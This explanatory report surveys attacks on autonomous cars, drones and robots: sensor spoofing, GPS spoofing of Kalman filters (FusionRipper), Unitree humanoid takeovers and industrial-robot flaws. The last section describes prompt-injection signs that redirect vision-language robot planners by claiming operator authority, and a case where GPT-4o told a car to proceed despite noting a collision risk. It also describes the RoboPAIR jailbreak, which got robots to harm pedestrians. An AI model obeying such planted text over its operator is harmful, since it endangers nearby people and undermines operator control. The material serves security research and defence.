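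Timestamp attacks are better evidence that combining sensors creates a new attack surface, since a car with one sensor has no readings from different sensors to mismatch. The camera patches also support this to some extent. They would not have affected a LiDAR-only detector, so adding a camera exposed it to an attack that needs no laser. The same can happen with any rule that lets data from one sensor cancel a detection from another.

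The evidence that fusion makes attacks harder mainly concerns the knowledge and position an attacker needs. Ordinary LiDAR spoofing mostly failed against fusion, and the attacks that succeeded needed full knowledge of the detectors, a real car in line with the laser, or access to the internal network. Such attacks need not be expensive, as the three-sensor object shows. They may also become much easier after the first success, since anyone can print a finished design. Fusion probably stops many casual attackers but gives much less protection against a specialist or anyone who obtains the specialist's design.

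### Cars that rely on cameras alone

A camera-only car has no LiDAR for an attacker to blind and no LiDAR clock to falsify, but it also has no other sensor to check the camera, which is the cheapest sensor to mislead. In the earlier example, an attempt to hide an object from a camera-only car succeeds 60% of the time. The rate falls to 18% if the car also has a LiDAR and accepts a detection from either sensor, but rises to 72% if it requires both to agree. Adding a LiDAR therefore helps against hiding attacks only if the software acts on a LiDAR detection that the camera doesn't confirm.

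Adding cameras helps less than adding a different kind of sensor, because a printed patch can appear in every camera that faces it. Extra cameras do protect against dirt on one lens. Cao and colleagues suggest that mounting sensors far apart would make an attack harder to design, because each sensor would see the object from a different angle. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Zhang and colleagues' error-propagation graphs show which attacks depend on a camera-only design. Patches that create or remove obstacles trigger braking or cause a collision only if no other sensor contradicts the camera, and the same is true of patches that hijack object tracking. ControlLoc, a tracking attack, caused simulated collisions by making a car ahead seem to drift aside. A LiDAR that showed the car still in the lane could have prevented them. None of the studies here compared a commercial camera-only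 car with a similar car that had more sensors, so how much the extra sensors help on the road is unknown.

Even cars with LiDAR and radar rely almost entirely on cameras for some tasks, such as reading signs and traffic lights. LiDAR can measure the shape of a stop sign but has difficulty with printed text and colour, and radar can't detect either. A robotaxi with all three sensors may therefore resist a poster that imitates an obstacle but still obey one that imitates a speed limit sign, unless its map shows a different limit.

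## False satellite signals and fused positioning

A robotaxi must know its position to check a doubtful speed limit sign against its map. It also uses that position to steer, so on a narrow street an error of less than half a metre can take it out of its lane.

Outdoor machines can find their position using satellite navigation, such as GPS. A receiver calculates where it is from the time radio signals take to arrive from several satellites. The signals are faint by the time they reach the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of who sent them. An attacker can jam them with noise so that the receiver can't calculate a position, or spoof them by sending stronger counterfeits that make it calculate a wrong one. *Drift with Devil* (Shen, Won and colleagues, 2020) cites a spoofer that cost only $223.

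### How a Kalman filter combines its sources

Most highly automated cars combine satellite positions with data from an inertial measurement unit (IMU) and a LiDAR locator. The IMU measures acceleration and rotation, from which software can calculate how the car has moved, but small errors add up. The LiDAR locator matches laser scans to a stored map, but it is less accurate in bad weather or when the map is outdated. *Robust and Precise Vehicle Localization based on Multi-sensor Fusion* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for Baidu Apollo that combined all three and was accurate to 5 to 10 centimetres.

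Their system uses a Kalman filter, the most common method. The filter predicts the car's position from the IMU and corrects the prediction whenever a satellite or LiDAR position arrives. In one dimension, the correction is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

K = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the uncertainty of the prediction and R is the uncertainty of the measurement, both expressed as variances (squared standard deviations). The Kalman gain, K, is the weight given to the measurement, between 0 and 1. After each correction, P falls to (1 − K) × P, and it grows again as the car moves. The filter usually also rejects a measurement as an outlier if (measurement − prediction)² ÷ (P + R) exceeds 3.841.

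Suppose a car is in the centre of its lane and a false satellite signal gives its position as 20 centimetres to the left. Apollo receives five LiDAR positions for each satellite position, so five correct LiDAR positions follow the false one. The figures below are illustrative and ignore the uncertainty that the car's movement adds between positions.

| | Filter confident | Filter unconfident |
|---|---|---|
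| Standard deviation of prediction | 5 cm | 20 cm |
| Standard deviation of satellite position | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| Standard deviation of LiDAR position | 5 cm | 50 cm |
| Weight on the satellite position (K) | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Error after the false signal | 4 cm | 16 cm |
| Error after five LiDAR corrections | 0.8 cm | 14 cm |
| Largest false offset that passes the outlier test | 22 cm | 44 cm |

The satellite signal is equally precise in both columns, so the unconfident filter gives it more weight only because the other sources have become less certain. If repeated false signals move that filter's estimate by about a metre, the outlier test starts rejecting the correct LiDAR positions, which can make the error worse.

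### FusionRipper

Shen, Won and colleagues found this take-over effect in Apollo's own filter. For each ten-second stretch of a four-minute recorded drive, they searched for the most damaging sequence of false satellite positions. In 76% of the stretches, fusion kept even the worst sequence from shifting the position estimate by 0.895 metres, which is enough to take a car off a typical local road. In 14%, the shift exceeded 2 metres because the error grew exponentially. On artificial data without sensor noise, the shift never exceeded 8 centimetres. The successful attacks therefore depended on ordinary sensor noise that made the filter less certain.

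An attacker outside the car can't see the filter's uncertainty, so the team's attack, FusionRipper, relies on how the car moves. The attacker follows the car, sends false satellite signals with a small constant offset and waits for the car to drift noticeably. The drift suggests that the filter is giving satellite data unusual weight, so the attacker then increases the offset quickly. The car steers to correct the false error and moves in the opposite direction.

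The team tested FusionRipper on six recorded drives. With up to two minutes per attempt, it shifted the position estimate far enough to drive the car off the road in at least 97% of attempts on every recording, and into the opposite lane in at least 91.3%. Successful attacks took about 30 seconds on average. On the Apollo recording, increasing the offset immediately instead of waiting for a weak moment worked only 10% of the time.

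These rates come from trying many settings on each recording and keeping the best. Settings chosen using other recordings succeeded 84.2% of the time for off-road attacks and 80.7% for wrong-way attacks. Besides a $223 transmitter, the attacker needs a way to measure the victim's position continuously to place the false position accurately. The researchers assumed that the attacker would do this from another self-driving car with similar sensors.

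The researchers changed the satellite positions in recorded data instead of transmitting false signals, partly because of the legal restrictions on spoofing. In a separate driving simulation, a car running Apollo hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Apollo's was the only production-grade filter available to the researchers, so they could not tell whether other companies' cars, such as Waymo's, had the same weakness. According to Synced (2021), the team warned 29 companies, of which 17 began investigating and one started work on a fix.

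### A second team's results

*The Ghost Navigator* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reran FusionRipper on an Apollo recording. The attack succeeded in 59.5% of off-road attempts and 45.5% of wrong-way attempts. The rerun added large errors to the attacker's measurements, including a delay for human reaction time, which may explain much of the drop from the original study's rates. The original study had also tested tripled measurement errors, without the delay, and still reported success rates of 84.3% for off-road attempts and 74.2% for wrong-way attempts. The original study's high rates therefore seem to depend on a precise and quick attacker.

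The second team's attack begins when the car is accelerating or cruising at speed. In their analysis, acceleration increased the weight given to satellite data, an effect the 2020 study had not identified as an important cause. *SSD*, a 2025 study of drones, also found that manoeuvres can increase a filter's reliance on satellites. The second team's attack succeeded in 82% of off-road attempts and 73.5% of wrong-way attempts. Comparing these rates with FusionRipper's favours the newer attack somewhat, because it started only during selected phases of the drive, while FusionRipper started anywhere.

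Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also made a real self-driving chassis hit a kerb at no more than 4 metres per second (about 14 km/h). The false positions again came from software, not a transmitter. The test shows that a wrong position estimate can steer a real vehicle off its path, but not that a spoofer could produce that estimate by radio in a moving car.

*SLAMSpoof* (2025) used false laser returns to shift LiDAR positions by at least 4.2 metres, more than the width of a typical lane, in real-world tests of three positioning algorithms. An attacker who could shift the satellite and LiDAR positions together would not have to wait for one of them to become less reliable. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (2026) simulates such a joint attack on a drone to test a defence.

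### Why position errors spread

An error in a car's estimated position can affect everything the car places on its map, whereas misdetecting one object can leave its other detections correct. The software places a pedestrian on the map by adding the pedestrian's distance and direction to the car's estimated position and heading. If the estimated position is a metre too far left, every pedestrian, parked car and cyclist on the map will be too. A one-degree heading error shifts an object 50 metres away by nearly 0.9 metres on the map.

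A constant shift in the position estimate doesn't change the distance between the car and the objects around it, so the car could still brake for someone directly ahead. A growing shift disrupts prediction more. If the estimate drifts sideways at half a metre per second, a parked car appears to move sideways at that speed, possibly into the lane. Errors of under a metre could produce the false prediction of an accelerating car described earlier in this way.

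Planning depends on the estimate even more directly. In Apollo, the perception software reports only obstacles, and the system relies on the position estimate to determine whether the car has left its lane. Even perfect obstacle detection would not stop the car from driving off an embankment. If the car strays into oncoming traffic, it may detect the other vehicles and brake, but their drivers may still be unable to avoid it.

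False satellite signals can also corrupt LiDAR data. A car's movement during a LiDAR scan distorts the scan, and the software may use satellite-based motion data to correct the distortion. Zhang, Luo and colleagues describe an attack that corrupts LiDAR detections in this way, but they doubt it is feasible because the attacker would need to see the victim's LiDAR data.

### Checking position against the lane

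A camera can detect that the car is leaving its lane without knowing where the lane is on a map. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2023) presents a defence based on this, called LD³. It compares the camera's measurement of the car's distance from the lane centre with the position filter's estimate. If the two disagree for long enough, the car stops in its lane.

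On four recorded drives, the defence detected every FusionRipper attack before the car touched a lane line, and it raised no false alarms. Intersections often have no lane markings, but only 0.8% of the successful attacks the team examined reached their goal on stretches of road without them.

Detecting the attack wasn't enough. In one comparison, the car braked as hard as it could but kept steering by the false position. More than 75% of attacks on one motorway recording still succeeded, because the car took about 7 seconds to stop. LD³ therefore gives the camera more weight while the car stops. On a full-size chassis at up to 4 metres per second, LD³ kept the final error within 10 centimetres. Without it, the vehicle drifted more than 2 metres before the researchers stopped it by remote control. The attack was again carried out in software, and the lane positions in this test came from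 the map instead of a camera.

An attacker who knew the defence perfectly and could exploit rare camera errors might move the car 1.29 metres undetected. Shen, Luo and colleagues consider this acceptable because it falls short of the 1.3 metres they set as the attack's goal on local roads. But in the 2020 study, a shift of only 0.895 metres was enough to take a car off a local road, so there may be no safety margin on narrow streets.

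Newer defences compare satellite positions with the vehicle's own motion. In *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Sabir, Pang and Ashraf (2026) detected both attacks in one dataset within four measurements of their start. *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) warns that a sophisticated spoofer can keep the false route consistent with the car's motion and the road network. It proposes also checking whether the camera shows the manoeuvre that the satellite data implies.

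### Drones, ships and aircraft

*A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that small drones typically lack the redundant sensors needed for robust fusion. A drone with only a satellite receiver and an IMU may still run a Kalman filter, but it has no second source of absolute position. An uncorrected acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes a position error of 18 metres after a minute. The filter therefore has to rely on the satellites in the long run, and a slow drift in a false satellite signal can look like an ordinary IMU error. A false signal that a car's LiDAR locator would usually correct can thus divert the drone.

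Drones usually have more room for error than cars. Shen, Luo and colleagues tested a defence that had worked on drones against attacks that aimed to push them about 50 metres off course. On cars, where half a metre matters, the defence was only slightly better than guessing.

Defense News' *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (2026) reports that Russian spoofing has sent Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace several times. One hit a Latvian oil depot on May 7, 2026 and exploded. Its explosives made it far more dangerous than its mass and speed alone would have, so diverting a small camera drone the same way would probably do much less harm. RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They're in Peru* (2026) notes that Ukraine also jams and spoofs satellite signals, using a system called Lima.

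Lithuania counted 36 Russian spoofing transmitters in Kaliningrad, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of up to 450 kilometres. That range probably applies to high-flying aircraft, because the signals travel in nearly straight lines and, at that distance, the curve of the Earth would block them from anything much below an altitude of 12 kilometres. To spoof a car, an attacker would need a transmitter much closer, which makes access harder even without counting the car's other sensors.

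Crewed aircraft in the same region have fared better than the drones. Gazeta's *A guerra invisível que está confundindo sinais de GPS*, which carries a BBC report, describes a British air force plane near the Russian border whose reported position jumped 300 kilometres. Its pilots switched to an older navigation system and continued safely. Recorded spoofing cases in the Baltic region rose from 17,243 in 2024 to 59,447 in 2025. Shen, Won and colleagues cite an investigation that found 9,883 spoofing events affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia. A crew can check a doubtful position against other instruments, but an uncrewed boat can do so only if its designers provided another source of position data.

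These numbers seem to conflict with CAPEC, a standard catalogue of attack patterns. According to *GNSS Spoofing Threat for V2X communications* (2026), CAPEC rates a gradual spoofing attack as highly unlikely because of the knowledge and materials required. That rating may be reasonable for an attack that has to move one car a metre without detection, but it is a poor guide to broad military interference, whose operators don't need to control where each receiver ends up.

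Jamming usually gives a machine more warning than spoofing, because the satellite position disappears instead of remaining plausible. A car can continue for a while on LiDAR and its IMU, much as it does in a tunnel. A drone without another position source may drift or have to land. Even a crewed aircraft can be at risk. Iowa Public Radio's *How GPS jamming and drones are creating new threats for civilian aviation* (2026) reports that a medical plane crashed into mountains at night after a military jamming exercise knocked out its GPS. The order of events alone doesn't prove that the jamming caused the crash.

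Attackers can also combine jamming with false signals. The Estonian broadcaster ERR, in *The Telegraph: Venemaa leidis viisi suunata droone Euroopasse*, describes Russian operators jamming a drone's receiver so that it searches for a new signal, then sending it a false one. Ukraine has responded partly with drones that navigate by camera and terrain recognition and can strike targets almost 500 kilometres from their operators. Satellite spoofing can't divert a drone that doesn't use satellite positions, but its designers then have to protect the camera.

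## Wireless and network flaws in commercial robots

Someone who spoofs a drone's satellite signals relies on the drone's own navigation software to take it off course. Some commercial robots have had flaws that let an attacker run commands on the robot's computer or imitate its remote control, without having to fool its sensors. Even with this access, an attacker may not be able to hurt anyone, because a separate controller may stop any movement that is too fast or too forceful, and a fence may keep people out of the robot's reach.

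### Unitree's Bluetooth flaw

The Chinese company Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoid robots in 2025, the most of any manufacturer, according to Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026). On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to put a new Unitree robot on their Wi-Fi. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports that the flaw affects the humanoid G1 and H1 and the four-legged Go2 and B2.

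The robots encrypted this connection, but with fixed keys that Makris had already made public. Anyone within Bluetooth range who had the keys could run commands with unrestricted rights over the operating system, without touching the robot or tricking its owner. The researchers published a working demonstration. They had first contacted Unitree in May, and the company had stopped answering in July. Nine days after the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had finished most of the fixes and would release them soon.

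The published demonstration only rebooted the robot. Makris warned that an attacker could also steal data or stop the owner from installing new software. These actions all involve control of the robot's computer, but to injure a bystander, an attacker would also have to make the robot move dangerously.

### From the computer to a punch

In autumn 2025, Qu Shipei and Xu Zikai of the security firm Darknavy hijacked two Unitree humanoids at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai. According to the fullest account, *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025) on the technology blog Fanatical Futurist, the researchers took over an internet-connected robot by speaking to its built-in AI agent. That robot then took over an offline one by short-range wireless in less than three minutes, and a hijacked robot walked up to a mannequin and punched it to the ground. Slashdot's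 *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, which quotes the news site Interesting Engineering, describes the same main events. Neither account specifies which robot threw the punch.

The blog calls the wireless link NFC, which normally works over a few centimetres, but this may be a mistranslation. *Skynet Starter Kit*, the abstract of a talk Qu, Xu and Xiao gave that December, lists Bluetooth and LoRa (a low-power radio technology) as the short-range links they exploited.

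According to heise's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the G1's handheld remote control uses a radio link with no encryption and very weak authentication, so the team could control the movements of someone else's G1 without ever having touched it. Unitree told them it could fix this flaw only in the next generation of hardware.

An attacker who imitates the remote control doesn't need to take over the robot's computer. The robot's own software keeps a humanoid upright, so the attacker doesn't need to know how to do that either. Miller and Valasek spent months learning which messages would steer a car, but a robot's remote control already has commands for walking and turning. However, the attacker can make the robot perform only the movements its software allows.

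To get past that restriction, the team spent about two weeks of intensive work altering the motion software. They unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on a cheaper version of the G1 and programmed the robot to throw powerful punches at a dummy when it heard a codeword. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a similar attack in which, after about a minute, a Unitree humanoid stopped responding to its controller and rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist. Xiao explained that the attacker first takes control remotely, then bypasses the official controller to command the motors directly.

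The second step is easier on robots sold to researchers. About 80% of Unitree's quadrupeds went to research, education and consumers in 2024. A robotics engineer told Qiao that such machines often ship with remote login and low-level motor control switched on. Customers want those functions for experiments. Carmakers usually turn them off before selling a car.

### Spread between robots

Makris and Finisterre warned that a hijacked robot could search for others within Bluetooth range and take them over without further help from the attacker. A worm that uses Bluetooth can reach only nearby robots, whereas one in the Jeep's cellular network could have reached cars in other states.

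How far the attack spreads depends on how many vulnerable robots each infected one meets. If each infected robot passes the attack on to 0.5 others on average, an outbreak that starts with one robot will reach an average of 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 robots in all. At 0.9 the average is 10, and above 1 the outbreak can keep growing until there are no nearby robots left to infect. One infection might reach every robot in a warehouse of 50, while a lone humanoid in a university laboratory can't infect others unless someone takes it near them, for example at a trade fair.

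The number of vulnerable robots is uncertain. Heise reports that the Darknavy team put sales of the G1 alone at more than 50,000. That is hard to reconcile with Xinhua's lower figure for all of Unitree's humanoids in 2025, unless the 50,000 includes other products.

Bluetooth remained a weak point in 2026. *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) describes how Olivier Laflamme spent about three months on Unitree's G1 and found two new flaws, one of which he could exploit from Bluetooth range. The attack depended partly on Unitree's cloud service, which would unlock a robot's key for any account holder without checking who owned the robot. The attack could spread from one robot to another, but Laflamme tested this on only two robots in the same room.

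Unitree responded better this time, adding the ownership check within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000. The check stops a stranger from obtaining the key in this way, but The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that owners could still recover their own robots' keys when Laflamme published. The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the remaining flaws.

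Laflamme's attack reached the computer that controls walking. He warned that an attacker could tamper with its movement software and disable collision detection and other safety checks. If he is right, those checks run on the same computer as the robot's other software, so they offer no protection once an attacker controls it.

### A network flaw in a factory robot

On 11 May 2026, the Danish company Universal Robots disclosed a flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that operates many of its collaborative robot arms, or cobots. Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) explains that an attacker who could reach a network service called the Dashboard Server could run commands on the robot's operating system without logging in. The company rated the flaw 9.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a scale that measures the effect on the computer, not the danger to people nearby.

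The attack worked only if someone had enabled the Dashboard Server in the robot's settings and the attacker could reach its network port. Universal Robots doesn't design its arms to be reachable directly from the internet, and a company firewall would normally block such a connection, so an attacker would usually need access to the factory's network first.

Access to a cobot's network may not be hard to get. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Vera Mens of the security company Claroty, who found the flaw, says that factory networks often lack internal barriers. An attacker who broke into an office computer on such a network might be able to reach every cobot in the plant.

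PolyScope 5.25.1 fixes the flaw. Factories that can't update immediately can disable the Dashboard Server, restrict it to trusted computers or isolate the robots behind a firewall. CISA's *Universal Robots Polyscope 5* (2026), an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency dated 14 May, states that the agency had received no reports of known public exploitation. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-38911* (2026) later described the flaw as exploited in real attacks, but the vulnerability tracker OffSeq (2026) had no evidence of that as of 30 October.

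Mens considers the mildest outcome to be control of a single cobot, which could endanger people. But neither advisory describes an attack that moved an arm dangerously or addresses whether an attacker could change the arm's safety limits.

An older flaw in the same service gave attackers a more direct way to move the arm. NVD's *CVE-2020-10265* records that the Dashboard Server let anyone who could connect start and stop programs or reset the safety system. An attacker could have started an ordinary program while a worker was leaning over the arm. The worker would not have expected the movement, but the arm's force and speed limits would still have applied.

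### Force and speed limits

ISO 10218 is the main safety standard for industrial robots. One part covers the robot, and the other covers its installation, including tools, fences and the surrounding workspace. ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, added limits for contact between robots and people, including limits on force, and the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 incorporated them. The limits are meant to keep contact near the threshold of pain, well below serious injury.

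| Part of the body | Sustained squeeze | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | None allowed |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

Separate pressure limits cover edges and small contact areas. To apply a force limit to a moving arm, engineers convert it into a speed. The specification models the body as a mass on a spring, which gives

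maximum speed = F ÷ √(μk)

1/μ = 1/(mass of robot) + 1/(mass of body part)

F is the force limit and k is the stiffness of the body part. For the chest, the specification uses a mass of 40 kg and a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. The robot's mass is taken as half the mass of its moving parts plus its full load. An arm with 20 kg of moving parts and a 5 kg load counts as 15 kg, which makes μ about 10.9 kg and the maximum speed about 0.54 metres per second. If an attacker raised the speed to 2 metres per second, the arm would hit the chest with about 1,040 newtons, nearly four times the limit.

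These numbers protect people only if the robot enforces them. The installer calculates the limits for the job and enters them as settings, and the arm's safety functions then compare its movement with them. Universal Robots' *UR e-Series Safety Functions and Safety I/O* (2018) states that any violation triggers a Category 0 stop, which immediately cuts power to the motors.

The safety functions have a Category 3 design, in which no single fault can disable them, and they meet Performance Level d, the second highest of five reliability levels. Level d requires a probability of dangerous failure below one in a million per hour. That figure covers random faults and does not measure how often a deliberate attack would succeed. Two safety processors that check each other will detect a broken sensor or a failed chip, but if both read the same altered speed limit, the check will not detect the change.

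An attacker who controls the computer that runs the arm's program but can't alter the safety settings can move the arm without warning. The safety functions will still stop the arm if it exceeds its speed or force limits, though a worker might get a painful knock. The limits offer less protection if the arm is holding a blade or something hot, because the installer's calculations may depend on the tool staying pointed away from people.

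If the attacker can also change the settings, the safety functions may work correctly but enforce a limit that is far too high. *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots* describes how researchers at the security firm IOActive remotely changed the safety settings on Universal Robots' older UR3, UR5 and UR10 arms in 2017. A single file could override the general limits, the limits on each joint and the boundaries of the workspace. Only the motors' strength and the arm's reach would then cap the force.

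It is unclear whether the 2026 flaw could lead to the same result on newer arms. Universal Robots' *Product Security* tells outside researchers not to influence, bypass or disable the safety system, so those who comply can't find out by experiment. The rule is sensible, since a careless test could seriously injure someone, but it leaves the most important question about such a flaw largely for the manufacturer to answer.

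### Fenced arms, cobots and humanoids

A conventional industrial arm can be much stronger than a cobot, and its controller can have equally serious flaws. *An experimental security analysis of an industrial robot controller* (2017) found that an attacker who changed an arm's motion control settings could make it unstable or overshoot its target, possibly causing physical damage. But a software attack can't remove the steel fence around an arm, and a switch on the gate normally stops the arm when someone enters. The switch keeps working during an attack if it cuts the power without going through the compromised computer.

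The main exception is maintenance, when a technician may have to work inside the fence with the power on. ISO 10218 then limits the arm to 250 millimetres per second, and the technician has to hold a switch halfway down to keep the arm moving. The arm stops if the technician lets go or clenches their hand. An attacker who could defeat both the speed limit and the switch would be far more dangerous then than during normal production.

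| Machine | What separates it from people | What can survive a takeover of the main computer |
|---|---|---|
| Fenced arm | Fence and gate switch | Both, if the switch is wired independently |
| Cobot | Force and speed limits | The limits, if the attacker can't change their settings |
| Mobile humanoid | Often only distance | Its modest mass and motor strength; other protections depend on the model |

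Humanoids work without a fence to protect people nearby. *Cybersecurity Assessment of Humanoid Ecosystem* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025) calls them "perimeter-less assets" because they work outside secured areas and anyone can walk up to them. It is also unclear whether the G1 has a separate safety controller, as a cobot does.

Even a humanoid working properly may exceed the force limits for cobots. Laflamme gives the G1's weight as about 90 pounds, or 41 kg. If half of that counts in a collision, the formula predicts that a G1 walking into someone at 1.5 metres per second would exert a force of about 870 newtons on their chest, three times the limit. The robot would have to slow to about 0.5 metres per second to comply. These estimates are rough because the formula is for industrial arms and a walking robot may bend or topple when it hits someone.

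An emergency stop is also less useful on a humanoid than on a cobot. A cobot's brakes hold it still when the power goes off, but a humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, and its fall can do more harm than a collision at walking speed. Someone also has to press the button in time. A robot walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 3 metres in two seconds, and a punch takes less than two seconds.

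Such machines have hurt people in accidents. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026) describes a malfunctioning humanoid that hit and injured an elderly spectator in Chengdu. Xu told Qiao that an out-of-control robot had injured a colleague's foot and that a quadruped had run into children at a robot conference in Beijing. None of these accounts attributes the incident to an attack.

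The large industrial arm is the strongest of the three machines but not the easiest to hurt a bystander with, because an attacker might need both access to the factory's network and a worker inside the fence. A vulnerable G1 is far weaker, but an attacker can reach it by radio while it is in the same room as potential victims.

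## Robots and vehicles directed by language models

The researchers who hijacked Unitree's G1 needed about two weeks to get past the limits of its motion software. But a robot directed by a general-purpose language model will attempt many tasks described to it in words, so an attacker who can influence the words or pictures it receives may not need to know anything about motors.

These robots typically use a vision-language model (VLM), which accepts images as well as text. Separate parts of the model convert the camera image and the written instruction into lists of numbers in the same form. The language model processes these together and produces its answer one word fragment at a time. In the simplest design, the answer is a short plan, such as picking up a banana and placing it in a blue basket, and ordinary control software carries out each step. In other designs, the model receives a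 new image after each movement and outputs the next position for the gripper or the next angle for each joint. A vision-language-action model (VLA) outputs movements directly, without a written plan.

Any writing in the camera image reaches the language model together with the operator's instruction, and neither carries proof of who wrote it. The messages inside the Jeep had the same weakness. Training can make a model tend to favour the operator, but unlike a digital signature, it does not verify who wrote the text. Planting text to exploit this lack of verification is called prompt injection. Unlike a patch on a stop sign, which makes a detector misread the sign, a prompt injection works when the model reads the text correctly and follows it.

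### Signs in view of the camera

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025), from UC Santa Cruz and Johns Hopkins, describes printed signs designed to take over drones and cars that use vision-language models (VLMs). The attacker can put a sign where the camera will see it but can't touch the machine or access its software. The attack is black-box, although the attacker can send test images to the same model and knows the standing instructions the machine gives it. A second language model suggests short phrases, using earlier failures to improve its suggestions. An optimisation program then picks the best phrase and colours.

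The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, on images the researchers had not used to design the signs.

| Attacker's aim | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone lands on the unsafe roof | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone follows the wrong car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |
| Car makes the wrong manoeuvre | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |

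Even without the attacker's sign, InternVL, a much smaller model, made the driving mistake the attacker wanted in a third of images. The sign raised that rate by only 18 percentage points, so this model's ordinary errors are at least as worrying as the attack.

The researchers also photographed printed signs from a small robotic car while another vehicle blocked its way. GPT-4o told the car to proceed in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with a sign on the other vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the rates were 17%, 54% and 42%. These figures count the models' commands, not collisions. For the drone, however, the researchers simulated the whole flight. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof, but with a sign on the roof strewn with debris, it landed there in 92% of runs.

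In one of the car tests, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision, then told the car to proceed because the sign suggested it was safe. A separate collision check that can brake regardless of the model's plan would be more useful here than sensor fusion. Sensor fusion would not correct the mistake, because LiDAR could only confirm an obstacle that the model had already detected.

Once an attacker has done the work of finding a good phrase, using it is easy. When Burbano and colleagues printed their phrases in plain black and white, the signs still worked against GPT-4o in 87% of tracking tests, but only 26% of landing tests. Signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked, so an attacker could choose a language that few passers-by would understand.

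### Which instructions a model follows

The largest test of such signs on robot planners comes from the Singapore University of Technology and Design. For *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) photographed a robot arm's workspace containing fruit, vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note. They asked three models to plan where to put a piece of fruit, but the arm never moved. The 5,670 trials covered 20 attack notes and one harmless note, three layouts and three wordings of the command, with each combination repeated ten times on each model.

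A trial counted as a success for the attacker if the model chose the item and basket specified in the note. The table shows results averaged over the three commands.

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label, such as a collection point | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 7% | 13% | 2% |
| Claimed authority, such as an operator or a safety notice | 72% | 70% | 11% |
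| Direct contradiction of the command | 29% | 35% | 7% |
| All attack notes | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

More detailed commands did not always help. Notes with a new sorting rule never worked when the operator only named the blue basket. When the operator gave the full sorting rule, these notes worked in 38% of Gemini's trials and 20% of GPT-4o's, apparently because there was then a rule for the note to replace.

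In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's resistance to attending less to text, and warn that a more conspicuous sign might overcome that resistance. Their counts only partly support this explanation. Qwen's explanations mentioned the note in about a quarter of trials, compared with half for Gemini. But when they did mention it, Qwen followed the note only about 21% of the time, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o, so Qwen also seems to have been better at rejecting the notes it read.

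Simple defences worked well. An instruction to ignore text in the scene reduced the success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o and nearly zero for the others. Covering all text in the image before the model saw it stopped every attack. But a robot that fetches medicine has to read labels, and a car has to obey a road worker holding up a sign, so machines like these have to judge whether an instruction suits the situation rather than ignore all text.

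A sign can also delay a model without redirecting it. Help Net Security's *An AI overthinking attack can tie a robot up* (2026) describes signs designed at Michigan Technological University that combine several demanding questions to make a model reason at length before answering. The largest slowdown was nearly sevenfold, on a model closely related to the one used to design the signs. A stationary robot is useless while it waits for the answer, but a moving robot that keeps following its last command could hit something.

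Both studies tested printed signs on models that were no longer the newest by late 2026. Current models may be better at rejecting such signs.

### Asking a robot to do harm

An attacker who can instruct a robot directly doesn't need a sign, but in 2024 this still took some effort because models often refused. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) introduced RoboPAIR, in which one language model writes a harmful request, the robot's model responds, and a third model scores the response from one to ten. The first model uses each score to improve its next request. Choi, in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, reports that RoboPAIR succeeded every time, including at getting self-driving systems to collide with pedestrians. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, notes that such methods are limited by the computing power and access to the target model they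 need.

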